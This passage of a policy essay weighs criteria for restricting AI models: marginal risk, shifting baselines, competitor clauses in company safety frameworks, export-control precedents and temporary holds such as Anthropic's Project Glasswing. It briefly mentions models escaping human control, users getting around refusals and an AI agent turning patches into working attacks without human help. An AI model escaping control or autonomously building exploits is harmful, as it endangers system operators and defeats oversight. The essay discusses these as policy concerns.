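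Newman and colleagues argue that companies should not be the only ones to decide what is safe enough, and point out that makers of food and medicines do not have the final say on their own products. If a government decides instead, officials could set a threshold that happens to catch a company they dislike. To reduce that risk, one body could set the threshold, another could run the tests, and a court could hear appeals.

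Someone has to apply any criterion for restricting models, so this objection applies to every criterion, not just capability. It is stronger against capability than against a count of users or training operations, because the person who designs a capability test has many more choices to make, even about how many tokens a model may use. Nobody currently has the authority to hold companies to a shared threshold. According to Anterola and colleagues, California's law penalises a developer only for failing to follow its own framework, so a company that wants to reduce its legal risk has a reason to promise less.

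## The case for restricting only what a model adds

A capability threshold applies to a model even if ten other models passed it last year. Some people argue that only the harm a restriction prevents can justify it, and that restricting the eleventh model prevents none if the people who would misuse it can get the same help elsewhere.

### The harm a restriction can prevent

Suppose 100 people a year try to break into hospital networks, and 20 of them succeed with existing tools. A developer then releases a new model, 60 of the 100 use it, and 21 succeed. Most of the attempts involved the model, but withdrawing it would prevent only one break-in a year, because the other 20 would happen anyway. That one break-in is the model's marginal risk, which is what to weigh against what people would lose if the model were withdrawn.

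People can lose a lot from a restriction that achieves little. A small hospital, for example, may lose a model it used to find weaknesses in its own network. Safeguards also use the developer's compute, and Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent. A restriction can even increase harm, because some customers whom a careful developer turns away will move to an open-weight model that nobody monitors.

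This argument depends on the substitute being about as good as the model. A library contains most of the chemistry information a model can provide, but it can't explain to a reader why his experiment failed. Two tools are substitutes only if the same people could get the same result from either with similar time, money and effort.

Some harms have no existing counterpart. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk of an attack without language models and then calculates how much the models add. It notes that this works differently when people lose control of an AI system, because there is no earlier rate of such events to compare with. For such harms, marginal risk equals total risk, so counting only what a model adds gives no reason to restrict it less.

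### A framework from 2024

The position owes much of its present form to Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Some of the 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, such as Meta and Hugging Face. They were responding to claims that open-weight models help criminals, and they thought anyone who makes such a claim about a particular kind of misuse should work through six steps:

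1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and criminal laws.
4. Give evidence of what open models add, considering that risk and those defences.
5. Consider how easily defenders could adapt, perhaps with the help of the same models.
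6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied the steps to two kinds of misuse and reached opposite conclusions. People had long used Photoshop to make sexual images of others without their consent, and one automated service on the messaging app Telegram had produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women. Open image models still added considerable marginal risk, because a user can fine-tune one to depict a particular person, and people with no skill can then use the result, often on a phone.

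Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk in automated searches for software flaws to be low. Attackers already had free search tools, defenders could use the new models too, and the researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models. They explicitly assumed that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically as models improved. That assumption looks much weaker since GPT-6 Astra found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser in 2026, so a low marginal risk in 2024 is poor evidence about today's models.

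They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six incomplete. An incomplete study may still be right, as they pointed out, but it cannot show by itself that open models increase risk. Nor does it show that the risk is low, which people who oppose restrictions sometimes forget. The framework also leaves out the benefits of releasing a model and dangers nobody has thought of yet.

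The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department, applied the same reasoning in its July 2024 report on open-weight models. The report, which President Biden's 2023 order had requested, compared open models with closed ones and with other existing technology. The agency concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights at that time, and advised the government to keep collecting evidence and be ready to act. This put the burden of proof on those who wanted a restriction.

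According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools. The paper proposes basing the precautions for an open-weight release on how the model ranks against the best closed models. A model ahead of them would get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release, while a model well behind them would need only simplified tests and self-governance.

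The weakness of this proposal is that criminals may not have access to the best closed model. When Anthropic supplied Claude Mythos only to vetted partners, an open-weight model somewhat weaker than Mythos would have been behind the frontier, but it could have given criminals far more capability than they had. The relevant baseline is what a would-be attacker can already get, which may be much less capable than the best model that exists.

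### "Net new" and "uniquely enable"

Several companies have written marginal risk into their safety policies, but they measure it against different things. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria, including that the outcome be "net new". This means that people without access to frontier AI could not bring it about with existing tools and resources, "e.g., available as of 2021". The comparison covers scale, cost and the type of attacker, so an attack that only a government could afford in 2021 is net new if a model lets a gang afford it.

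The year matters because 2021 predates ChatGPT. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* keeps the same year for biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI (2026) published it on May 28 to show how its practices fit new laws, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. But the lowest cyber tier covers help "equivalent to publicly available resources", without specifying a year. Those resources now include other AI models, so this part of the baseline rises over time.

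Meta's first framework, from February 2025, based its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A model reached the critical level only if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, classes such thresholds as outcome-based because they start from a disaster to avoid rather than an ability to measure.

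The words "necessary" and "critical" create a logical problem when more than one model could enable the same harm. Suppose two companies release equally capable models in the same week, and terrorists could carry out an attack with either. Removing only one model would not prevent the attack, so neither is necessary or critical, yet restricting both would have prevented it. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes a legal parallel. A man works in five asbestos mines, and exposure in any two is enough to make him fatally ill. Each mine's owner can say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Some courts still hold every owner liable, and their reasoning is sound, because otherwise no one would be responsible for a harm with several sufficient causes.

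*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) gives another reason to object to "uniquely". A company that compares its new model with earlier AI systems, rather than with people working without AI, may come to see a growing ability to do harm as acceptable progress.

### When a rival releases first

Some policies go further and let a company relax its safeguards because of what a competitor has done. Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors. The table combines their findings with those of the Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*.

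| Company and policy | Baseline | Effect of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 2021 tools for choosing which dangers to track; a rival's model for setting safeguards | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without comparable ones |
| Anthropic, May 2025 (since replaced) | The world of 2023 for the first assessment; a rival's model for setting safeguards | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
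| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Publicly available models with weaker security | Google may change how strongly it protects a model against theft |
| Meta, February 2025 | Existing tools, including other frontier models | A model is critical only if the scenario needs it |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Current tools and information, including open-weight models | Helps decide whether a model has reached a capability level |
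| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | A model reaches a threshold only if it adds material help |

OpenAI and Anthropic thus used a fixed baseline to decide whether a model was dangerous and a moving one to decide what to do about it. This is reasonable, because strict safeguards on a dangerous hosted model may achieve little if anyone can download an equally dangerous one. But a company under commercial pressure could use the moving baseline to justify weakening safeguards on a model it had judged dangerous by the fixed one.

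Under its clause, OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to support that claim. The requirement for stronger safeguards stops companies from undercutting one another without end, but the least careful company still determines how far the others may lower theirs.

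Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can meet such conditions. A company would have to know how capable the rival's model is, when Anthropic could not tell for certain whether even its own Claude Opus 4 had passed a threshold. It would also have to know how well the rival's safeguards work, and rivals may keep some of them secret. It would then have to show that relaxing its own safeguards leaves total risk about the same.

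Removing safeguards to match a rival's dangerous model leaves the total risk of misuse unchanged only if criminals know the rival's model exists, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing by using both. The last condition is the least likely to hold, because one model may be good at planning an attack and another at writing the code. Removing a famous assistant's safeguards may also help criminals who had never heard of an obscure rival.

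The risk of accidents depends on exposure, so the fact that someone else has already released a similar model is a poor defence for releasing another. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice harms more people if more people use it, even if a rival's chatbot gives the same bad advice to its own users. If each of two models has an independent 1 percent chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2 percent.

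Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The old clause on competitors applied to safeguards, on the grounds that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". The new condition extends similar reasoning to pauses, since a company that stops while its rivals continue may achieve nothing except losing its place. But when each company is judged separately, two that are level both lack a significant lead, so neither has to pause, even though a pause by both might reduce the danger considerably.

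Regulators in other industries rarely excuse a company because a competitor is worse. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because another company had killed more passengers. European transport regulation does compare new systems with existing ones, but it requires new systems to be at least as good overall, which keeps standards from falling.

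### Precedents in export control

Governments have long had to decide whether to restrict a product that foreigners can buy elsewhere. Under American rules on foreign availability, officials look at whether a controlled country can actually get a comparable product from a non-American source, in quantities sufficient to make the American control ineffective. Even then, the Export Administration Act of 1979 let the president keep a control if removing it would harm national security, and had the government negotiate with the supplying countries to end the supply. Congress thus recognised that a government can sometimes remove the substitute instead of lifting the restriction.

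The requirement of sufficient quantities makes sense for machine tools but not for open-weight models, because a single copy can be duplicated for anyone who wants it. A hosted foreign model is more like a machine tool, since its supplier can run out of computing capacity or turn customers away.

American encryption rules, which follow an international agreement, have a mass-market exception. A product is exempt from the strictest controls if anyone can buy it through ordinary retail channels and install it without much help, and if the user can't easily change how it encrypts. Some products also need a notice to the government or a review. The exception depends on how a company sells the product, so a new program can qualify before many people have bought it.

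The exception would work badly as a template for AI rules. A company could qualify for it just by putting a model on general sale, which is the decision a regulator might want to review. Open-weight models would fail a condition like the one about changing the encryption, because users can remove a model's safeguards. Encryption also mostly protects the person who uses it, whereas the worst uses of a powerful model harm other people.

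In January 2025 the Biden administration placed model weights under export control for the first time. The rule covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. It exempted published weights and any closed model less capable than the most capable open-weight model, because controlling such a closed model would have achieved little when foreigners could download a better one. The second exemption put the marginal-risk argument into law almost exactly. It also meant that a single developer in any country could have lifted the controls from a group of closed models by publishing the weights of a stronger one. The Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal in May 2025, days before most of it would have taken effect, so it is not known how officials would have ranked models by capability.

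### The European "similarly safe" rule

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, also treats some models more lightly because they resemble others. A company can test a model less if it is about as safe as a reference model, or safer. Broadly, the new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant tests of dangerous abilities, apart from a negligible margin of error, and the company must know of no difference between the two that would increase the risk. The company must also know the reference model well, which is easy to show for its own models but difficult for a competitor's.

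The European rule compares a new model with one whose risks someone has already found acceptable, so similarity is evidence that the new model is safe. The companies' rival-release clauses instead apply when a competitor has released a model without adequate safeguards, and similarity to that model is evidence only that a restriction might be futile. The European rule also allows no deliberate increase in risk from one model to the next, so risk should not rise gradually unless small measurement errors accumulate.

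The code is less clear about comparisons with competitors. Williams and colleagues think it permits comparisons with open models for security against theft, but they are unsure whether it permits comparisons with competitors for other safety measures. Protecting a model's weights from theft is of limited use when a similar model can be downloaded for free.

### Availability and common use

Availability is easy to confuse with common use. An ability is available if someone who wants to misuse it can get it, and it is in common use if many people have it for lawful purposes. Suppose a student publishes the weights of a model that can break into company networks, and 300 people download it. Under a common-use test, the model would not be protected from restriction, because hardly anyone has it. Under a marginal-risk test, it would become part of the baseline at once, because anyone else can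 download it too.

An assistant can have a billion users without making the ability to write attack software available to them, provided it reliably refuses such requests. If users can easily get around the refusals, the ability is available even if the developer prohibits its use. Anthropic relied on availability rather than user numbers when it said that the abilities at issue in Claude Fable 5 could be found elsewhere.

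A model's popularity still has some effect on its availability. Criminals are more likely to have heard of a popular model, and popular models tend to come with guides and convenient software. Hardware matters too, because a model that needs a room full of specialised chips is available only to people who can afford them. One freely downloadable model is therefore enough to put an ability in the baseline for an expert with good equipment, but not always for a novice with a laptop.

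### Ten small steps

The most serious objection to marginal risk is that the baseline moves. Suppose a regulator allows any release that raises the total risk of cyberattacks by no more than 10 percent over the previous release. If every release adds exactly that much, total risk after *n* releases is

*R*ₙ = *R*₀ × 1.1ⁿ

where *R*₀ is the risk at the start. The table sets *R*₀ at 100.

| Release | Total risk | Increase over previous release | Increase over start |
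|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 121 | 10% | 21% |
| 5 | 161 | 10% | 61% |
| 10 | 259 | 10% | 159% |

After ten releases, the risk has increased by about 159 percent, although no release failed the test. A single release that raised the risk by that much would have failed. A developer can therefore get a large increase approved by dividing it into small ones, and may do so unintentionally, because companies now release improved models every few months.

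A percentage limit also allows larger steps as risk grows. If the harm starts at $1 billion a year and the limit is 10 percent, the first release may add $100 million and the tenth about $236 million. Koessler and colleagues recommend stating marginal risk in absolute terms because a 5 percent increase in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than the same percentage increase in deaths from sharks. A fixed limit of $100 million per release would slow the growth in harm, but ten releases would still double the initial amount.

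The example assumes that the added risk lasts, but some of it may fade between releases as defenders repair software and police learn new methods. If it fades as fast as new models add to it, total risk stays level and the moving baseline causes no harm. A regulator would have to measure total risk to know whether this is happening, and a test of marginal risk alone does not require that measurement.

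The Frontier Model Forum calls this problem "risk creep". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that developers use inconsistent baselines, which makes a rise in total risk harder to notice.

With several developers, the marginal risk from each can look small even when the total risk is enormous. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, attacks the concept of marginal risk for "the way it justifies unacceptable risk-taking". A participant in the discussion reasons that with three to ten frontier developers, the marginal risk from one should be only three to ten times lower than the total, but it can be much lower. If three developers each have an independent 80 percent chance of causing the same disaster, the chance that it happens is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2 percent. Without one of them, it is 1 − 0.2², or 96 percent. Each can truthfully say that its withdrawal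 would reduce the risk by only 3.2 percentage points, about one thirty-first of the total.

Koessler and colleagues warn of a worse version, in which companies also count the models they expect their competitors to release. Each company might then act recklessly because it expects the others to.

### Ways to stop the drift

One remedy is to set the baseline at a fixed date, as OpenAI did with 2021. If the limit is 10 percent above the starting level, the second release in the example fails. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) favours comparing models with standard tools such as internet searches. It rejects comparing them with every available model, because some widespread models lack adequate safeguards and can already do significant harm.

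A fixed baseline becomes less realistic every year. Researchers comparing a model's help with the tools of 2021 will eventually struggle to find volunteers who still use only those tools. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, points out that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI, and that a fixed standard could hold back careful companies while others carry on. More seriously, a fixed baseline may lead to restricting a model that adds nothing to what criminals already have, which the marginal-risk argument was meant to avoid. A fixed date is more useful for judging whether an ability is dangerous than whether a restriction would help.

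A regulator could instead cap the cumulative increase, which is what people care about. With a cap of 50 percent, the first four releases in the example would pass and the fifth would fail, even though the fifth company added no larger a percentage than the others. Companies would therefore hurry to release before the allowance ran out. The regulator could share out the allowance in advance or sell it, as some governments do with permits to pollute.

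Nobody appears to have worked out such a cap for the whole industry. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes a similar "risk budget" for a single AI system, which limits how much each component may contribute to expected harm. An industry-wide version would need an agreed estimate of total risk, and companies have barely begun to state how much risk they would accept from their own models. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' policies and gave every company less than 25 percent for defining its risk tolerance. Open-weight models make a cap even harder to maintain, because nobody can recall them once total risk exceeds it.

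*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* makes more modest recommendations: that developers state whether their baseline includes existing AI models, be more open about risk factors, and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. Companies could easily state their baselines now, and outsiders could then see when a baseline changed.

The remaining option is to include in the baseline only tools that are hard to withdraw, such as textbooks, ordinary software and open-weight models that people have already downloaded. The baseline would exclude hosted models that the same government could restrict, so two companies with equally dangerous hosted models could not each avoid restriction by citing the other's. This rule keeps the valid point in the marginal-risk argument, that restricting something people will have anyway is useless,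 without treating a competitor's current business decision as fixed.

For hosted models, this is the best of the three criteria, but it needs additions. A company should not be able to count weights it published itself as part of the baseline, or it could escape restrictions on its hosted model by releasing a copy. Regulators would also have to consider who can run a published model, because a free download does not help every novice. The baseline would still rise whenever a developer anywhere published a more dangerous model. How quickly it rises depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones, and on whether governments review the most capable open-weight models before release, when a restriction can still have an effect.

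## The case for holding back new models for a time

When a developer finishes training a model, nobody knows whether it helps criminals do anything they can't already do until someone tests it. If the tests find a dangerous new ability, the people who must defend against it need time to prepare. Both are reasons to hold a new model back temporarily, but not permanently.

Delaying a release for testing makes sense for any model that might be dangerous, even one that turns out to be weaker than its competitors, but only until the tests are finished. A delay to give defenders time to prepare makes sense only if the model would give attackers an ability they lack, and only until the defences are ready or attackers get that ability elsewhere. The Regulatory Review's *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps* recommends that governments concentrate on novel threats instead of familiar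 risks, which is close to the marginal-risk view. A government that took this advice would still need time to find out whether a model poses a novel threat.

Delay has a price, so the wait for tests is worthwhile only if

*p* × *d* × *H* > *b* × *t*

where *p* is the chance that the model is dangerous, *d* the chance that testing reveals the danger in time to prevent the harm, *H* the harm, *b* the benefit people lose each week and *t* the number of weeks. Suppose a model is worth $100 million a week and tests take four weeks, so that waiting costs $400 million. If *p* is 1 percent and *d* is 50 percent, the tests prevent half a percent of *H* on average. They pay for themselves if the harm would exceed $80 billion, as a pandemic's would, but not if it would be $10 billion. If the tests cannot detect the danger at all, waiting for them achieves nothing, however great the harm.

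### Old and new in food and chemicals law

Food and chemicals laws have long treated new products more strictly than those already in use. Three of these laws use a cutoff date to separate the two.

| Law | What counts as old | What a new product needs |
|---|---|---|
| EU novel-food rule | Food that people in the EU ate to a significant degree before 15 May 1997 | Authorisation, normally after a scientific safety assessment |
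| US food law | An ingredient in common use in food before January 1, 1958, if experts generally accept that this experience shows it to be safe | Scientific evidence that experts generally accept, or approval as a food additive |
| US Toxic Substances Control Act | A chemical already on the market when the Act took effect in 1977 | Notice to the Environmental Protection Agency at least 90 days before production |

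The European cutoff date is the day the first EU regulation on novel foods came into force. Chia seeds counted as new under this rule and needed authorisation in 2009, although people in Central America had eaten them for centuries. The current regulation offers an easier route for foods with at least 25 years of safe use in a country outside the EU.

Common use helps to establish a right in arms law, but in these food laws it is evidence of safety, on the theory that people would have noticed if a popular food made them ill. But people notice some harms much more readily than others. Food makers used partially hydrogenated oils for most of the twentieth century, and the US Food and Drug Administration stopped treating them as generally safe only in 2015, because they contribute to heart disease. Heart disease is so common that people could not have traced their own cases to these oils.

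Adding a fixed date to the common-use test for AI would stop a company from escaping the rule by rushing a product to a million people, because only use before that date would count. But the date would soon become useless because AI developers replace their models within months. If a law had set the date at January 1, 2025, almost every model in use today would count as new.

The chemicals law shows how products that predate a cutoff can go largely untested and unrestricted. When the Environmental Protection Agency began reviewing chemicals in 1979, about 62,000 were already on the market, and their makers could keep selling them without testing them. To order a test, the agency generally first needed evidence that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that many people were exposed to it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in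 2005 that the agency had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 and had restricted only five chemicals or groups of chemicals. One of the five was asbestos, but a federal appeals court had overturned most of that ban in 1991.

New chemicals got more scrutiny than old ones but little testing. The same audit found that the agency had reviewed about 32,000 new chemicals and acted to reduce the risks of some 3,500. But the law did not require a company to test a chemical before notifying the agency, and only about 15 percent of the notices included any health or safety test data. Officials mostly estimated a new chemical's dangers by comparing it with known ones. In 2016 Congress required the agency to start evaluating old chemicals systematically and to reach a decision on every new one.

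### Huber's criticism

In *The Old-New Division in Risk Regulation* (1983), the American lawyer and engineer Peter Huber criticized the practice of regulating new products more strictly than old ones. Regulators keep a new product out until its maker satisfies them, but have to prove harm before they can remove an old one. New products usually replace old ones and are often safer, because their designers have learned from earlier mistakes. A strict rule for new products can therefore increase total risk by keeping riskier ones in use. Huber wanted regulators to compare a new product with whatever people would use without it.

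For example, the economist Howard Gruenspecht argued in 1982 that tighter emission limits for new cars could increase pollution for some years, because the limits make new cars more expensive and people then keep their old ones longer.

The criticism fits AI well in some cases. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra was much harder to jailbreak than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. If a regulator had held back Astra and left Sol on sale, criminals would have been kept on a model that was easier to jailbreak but also less capable. The net effect on risk is uncertain, but under a rule based only on the new model, the regulator would never consider it.

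Supporters of innovation without prior permission go further. Adam Thierer, whose book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) popularized the phrase, holds that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky had supplied much of the reasoning in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He argued that people learn what is safe by trial and error, so a society that forbids trials until someone guarantees they are harmless loses knowledge that would have made it safer. Software developers see this when users find faults within days that testers never imagined.

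Trial and error works only when the errors are survivable and someone notices them. Bad tax advice from an assistant meets both conditions, but when a model helps someone make a contagious disease, the error may be neither survivable nor noticed. The argument for trial and error is therefore weakest for the few dangers that first led people to propose restrictions.

One can also accept Huber's diagnosis and draw the opposite conclusion, that regulators should examine old products more strictly. Congress did this with chemicals in 2016. This would be fairly easy for hosted models, because a developer can retest an old model with the methods it uses on new ones, then add safeguards or withdraw the model if it does badly.

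A short restriction also entrenches old technology much less than a permanent one. Stricter rules do a lot of damage if they keep an old power station running for 30 extra years, but a three-month hold on a new model leaves people with the old one for only three months. This is a good answer to Huber as long as the restriction ends.

### Adaptation buffers

Ideally, a restriction meant to help defenders would last until their defences catch up. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, named the time available for this the "adaptation buffer". It begins when people can clearly foresee that criminals or terrorists will soon be able to use AI for some purpose, and ends when AI with that ability is widely available.

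She starts from the premise that an ability is expensive to develop the first time and then rapidly becomes cheaper. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. She compares this with an imaginary world in which a small nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. A permanent ban on dangerous AI abilities would likewise become more invasive and less effective. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* adds that even nuclear controls, which do have uranium as a physical bottleneck, have needed decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

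Toner sees two ways to lengthen a buffer. Forecasters can identify a dangerous ability earlier, for example through trials of how much a model helps novices. Developers can delay wide access, and she approves of the current practice of keeping the most advanced models private while open equivalents appear months or years later. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens.

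The buffer is useful only if people use it to prepare. For cyberattacks, Toner suggests training the operators of power grids and water systems, building the best available models into defensive software, and planning for recovery after a major attack. For biology, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing vaccines that work against many viruses, stockpiling protective equipment, and improving the detection of outbreaks. She offers these as illustrations and says she is not an expert in either field. Many of these measures need no AI, and most would be useful even if the feared attack never came. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already proposed this kind of adaptation in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They define it as reducing the expected harm from an ability that has spread to a given extent.

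Toner acknowledges that the buffers may be too short if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive together, and that a new technique could suddenly make models people have already downloaded much better at hacking. She also does not expect adaptation to work as well against AI systems that escape human control, because people have never had to adapt to machines more capable than themselves. Delaying public release may not help at all with such systems. An article in Lawfare points out that some of the most serious risks might come from models that companies use internally.

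### Project Glasswing

The best test of the idea so far is Project Glasswing, which began on April 7, 2026. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to organisations whose software many others depend on. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations. The company offered them up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Willison, an independent software developer, wrote that day in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026) that extra time for trusted teams was a reasonable trade-off.

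Access then widened in steps, apart from an interruption that the US government ordered in June.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use a Mythos-class model |
|---|---|
| April 7 | About 50 organisations |
| June 2 | Anthropic invites about 150 more from over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare |
| June 9 | The public gets Claude Fable 5, which hands risky requests to a weaker model; partners get Mythos 5 |
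| August 21 | Business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their own code, without giving it instructions directly |
| October 6 | Security professionals who pass Anthropic's checks can apply for one of three levels of access |

By May 22, according to Anthropic, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic put the number of verified flaws from April to July at 129,000 or more. This figure comes from a survey of only some of the partners, and outsiders cannot check it.

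Repairs went much more slowly in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic itself used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 such projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Security experts examined 1,752 of the flaws rated serious and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were serious. At that rate, the scan would have found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. By May 22 Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to send its reports more slowly.

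If those 75 repairs took the 45 days since the launch, repairing 3,900 flaws at the same pace would take more than six years. Anthropic expected the pace to increase, and its count probably missed some patches that maintainers didn't announce. But Anthropic also predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, so even a tenfold increase in pace might have been barely enough.

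Later counts also show few repairs. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found in September that Anthropic's public ledger listed 202 repairs out of 26,153 findings, although the company's dashboard listed 421. Patrick Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, also found that Claude had rated 91.5 percent of the flaws as serious, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports Garrity's November count of 217 repairs out of 37,966 findings, or 0.57 percent. The ledger had therefore gained 15 repairs while the number of findings grew by almost 12,000. The true gap is smaller, because Anthropic rarely updates the ledger and many of the findings are minor or unconfirmed. The counts also appear to leave out the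 partners' repairs to their own code, where Glasswing seems to have worked best.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and criticises Anthropic for asking the public to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic points to outside tests, such as the UK AI Security Institute's report that Mythos was the first model to carry out both of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish. Schneier and Anthropic could both be right, because carrying out an attack takes more than finding a flaw. If they are, withholding Mythos was a reasonable precaution against attackers, but defenders without it could have found many of the same flaws with models already on sale.

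Anthropic widened access mainly because safeguards had improved, and it did not claim that the defences had caught up. On June 2 the company wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later it released Fable 5 with safeguards that it considered strong enough. The work may have been almost finished on June 2, but outsiders could not tell, because Anthropic had not published a standard that the safeguards had to meet. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient.

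The unrestricted model is still limited to vetted users, and its successor is available only to vetted defenders and life scientists, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Under the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), an independent researcher or a volunteer who maintains free software can now apply for the lowest level of access with a passport and a description of their work. This is an improvement on April, when organisations began two months of lobbying for access, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes. But in one test with Claude Opus 5.5, the safeguards at the lowest level still blocked 46 of 50 tasks. Those at the middle level blocked none, but only organisations can get that level. The highest level is for organisations that test systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews their applications with the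 US government.

Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that by November Microsoft had issued more than 5,100 security fixes in 2026, compared with an average of around 100 a month the year before, and credits AI tools in general for the increase. Researchers had registered roughly 95,000 flaws during the year, of which only about 200 were on the US government's list of those that attackers are known to use. However, a fix protects only people who install it, and attackers can also use it to find the flaw. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that Google discovered an operation in which an AI agent turned newly released patches into working attacks without human help. A hospital that takes a month to install updates may therefore be in more danger just after a fix is released than before.

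### The newest model is always new

A government might want to make such delays compulsory for whichever model is the most advanced. Such a rule would always cover some model, however harmless. It would cover next year's leading model even if that model had improved only at writing poetry. A rule for the most advanced language models would also have covered GPT-2. OpenAI withheld the largest version, which wrote fairly coherent paragraphs, in February 2019 because it feared that people would use it for fake news and spam. It published the model that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse.

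The same rule would lift restrictions on a dangerous model as soon as a competitor overtook it, even if no one had repaired anything. Toner's distinction between targeting the frontier and targeting a fixed ability explains the mistake. Targeting the frontier suits a government that wants to know how fast AI is advancing or which companies could build the most powerful systems. To prevent misuse, a government has to target a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, because that ability stays equally dangerous when better models appear.

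A rule for untested models has a milder version of the same fault, because every model is untested at first, including the minor updates released every few weeks. The EU reduces this burden by treating models more lightly if they are about as safe as a known one. The remaining models could wait for a short, fixed time while testers check them for a few named abilities. Those that lack these abilities would go on sale whatever their rank. For the others, the regulator could extend the wait until a stated date and for a stated purpose, such as giving the makers of the main operating systems time to repair flaws that the model found.

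Such a rule must also specify what happens if the regulator does nothing. Under the original chemicals law, a company could start production if the agency did not act within the 90 days. Since 2016 companies have had to wait for a decision, and the Government Accountability Office found in 2023 that the agency usually missed the deadline. For a hosted model, the older arrangement is better, because the developer can still withdraw the model if the regulator objects after the deadline. For open weights, automatic expiry could make an official's mistake permanent, so the regulator should have to decide before the developer publishes them.

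## Wide use and large size as reasons for stricter rules

The delays discussed so far apply to models that hardly anyone uses yet. Other laws put the heaviest duties on products that many people use, or on companies that earn a lot. Supporters of these laws think wide use should make an AI developer answerable for more. This reverses the common-use test, under which wide use may protect a rifle from a ban.

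### Faults that reach everyone at once

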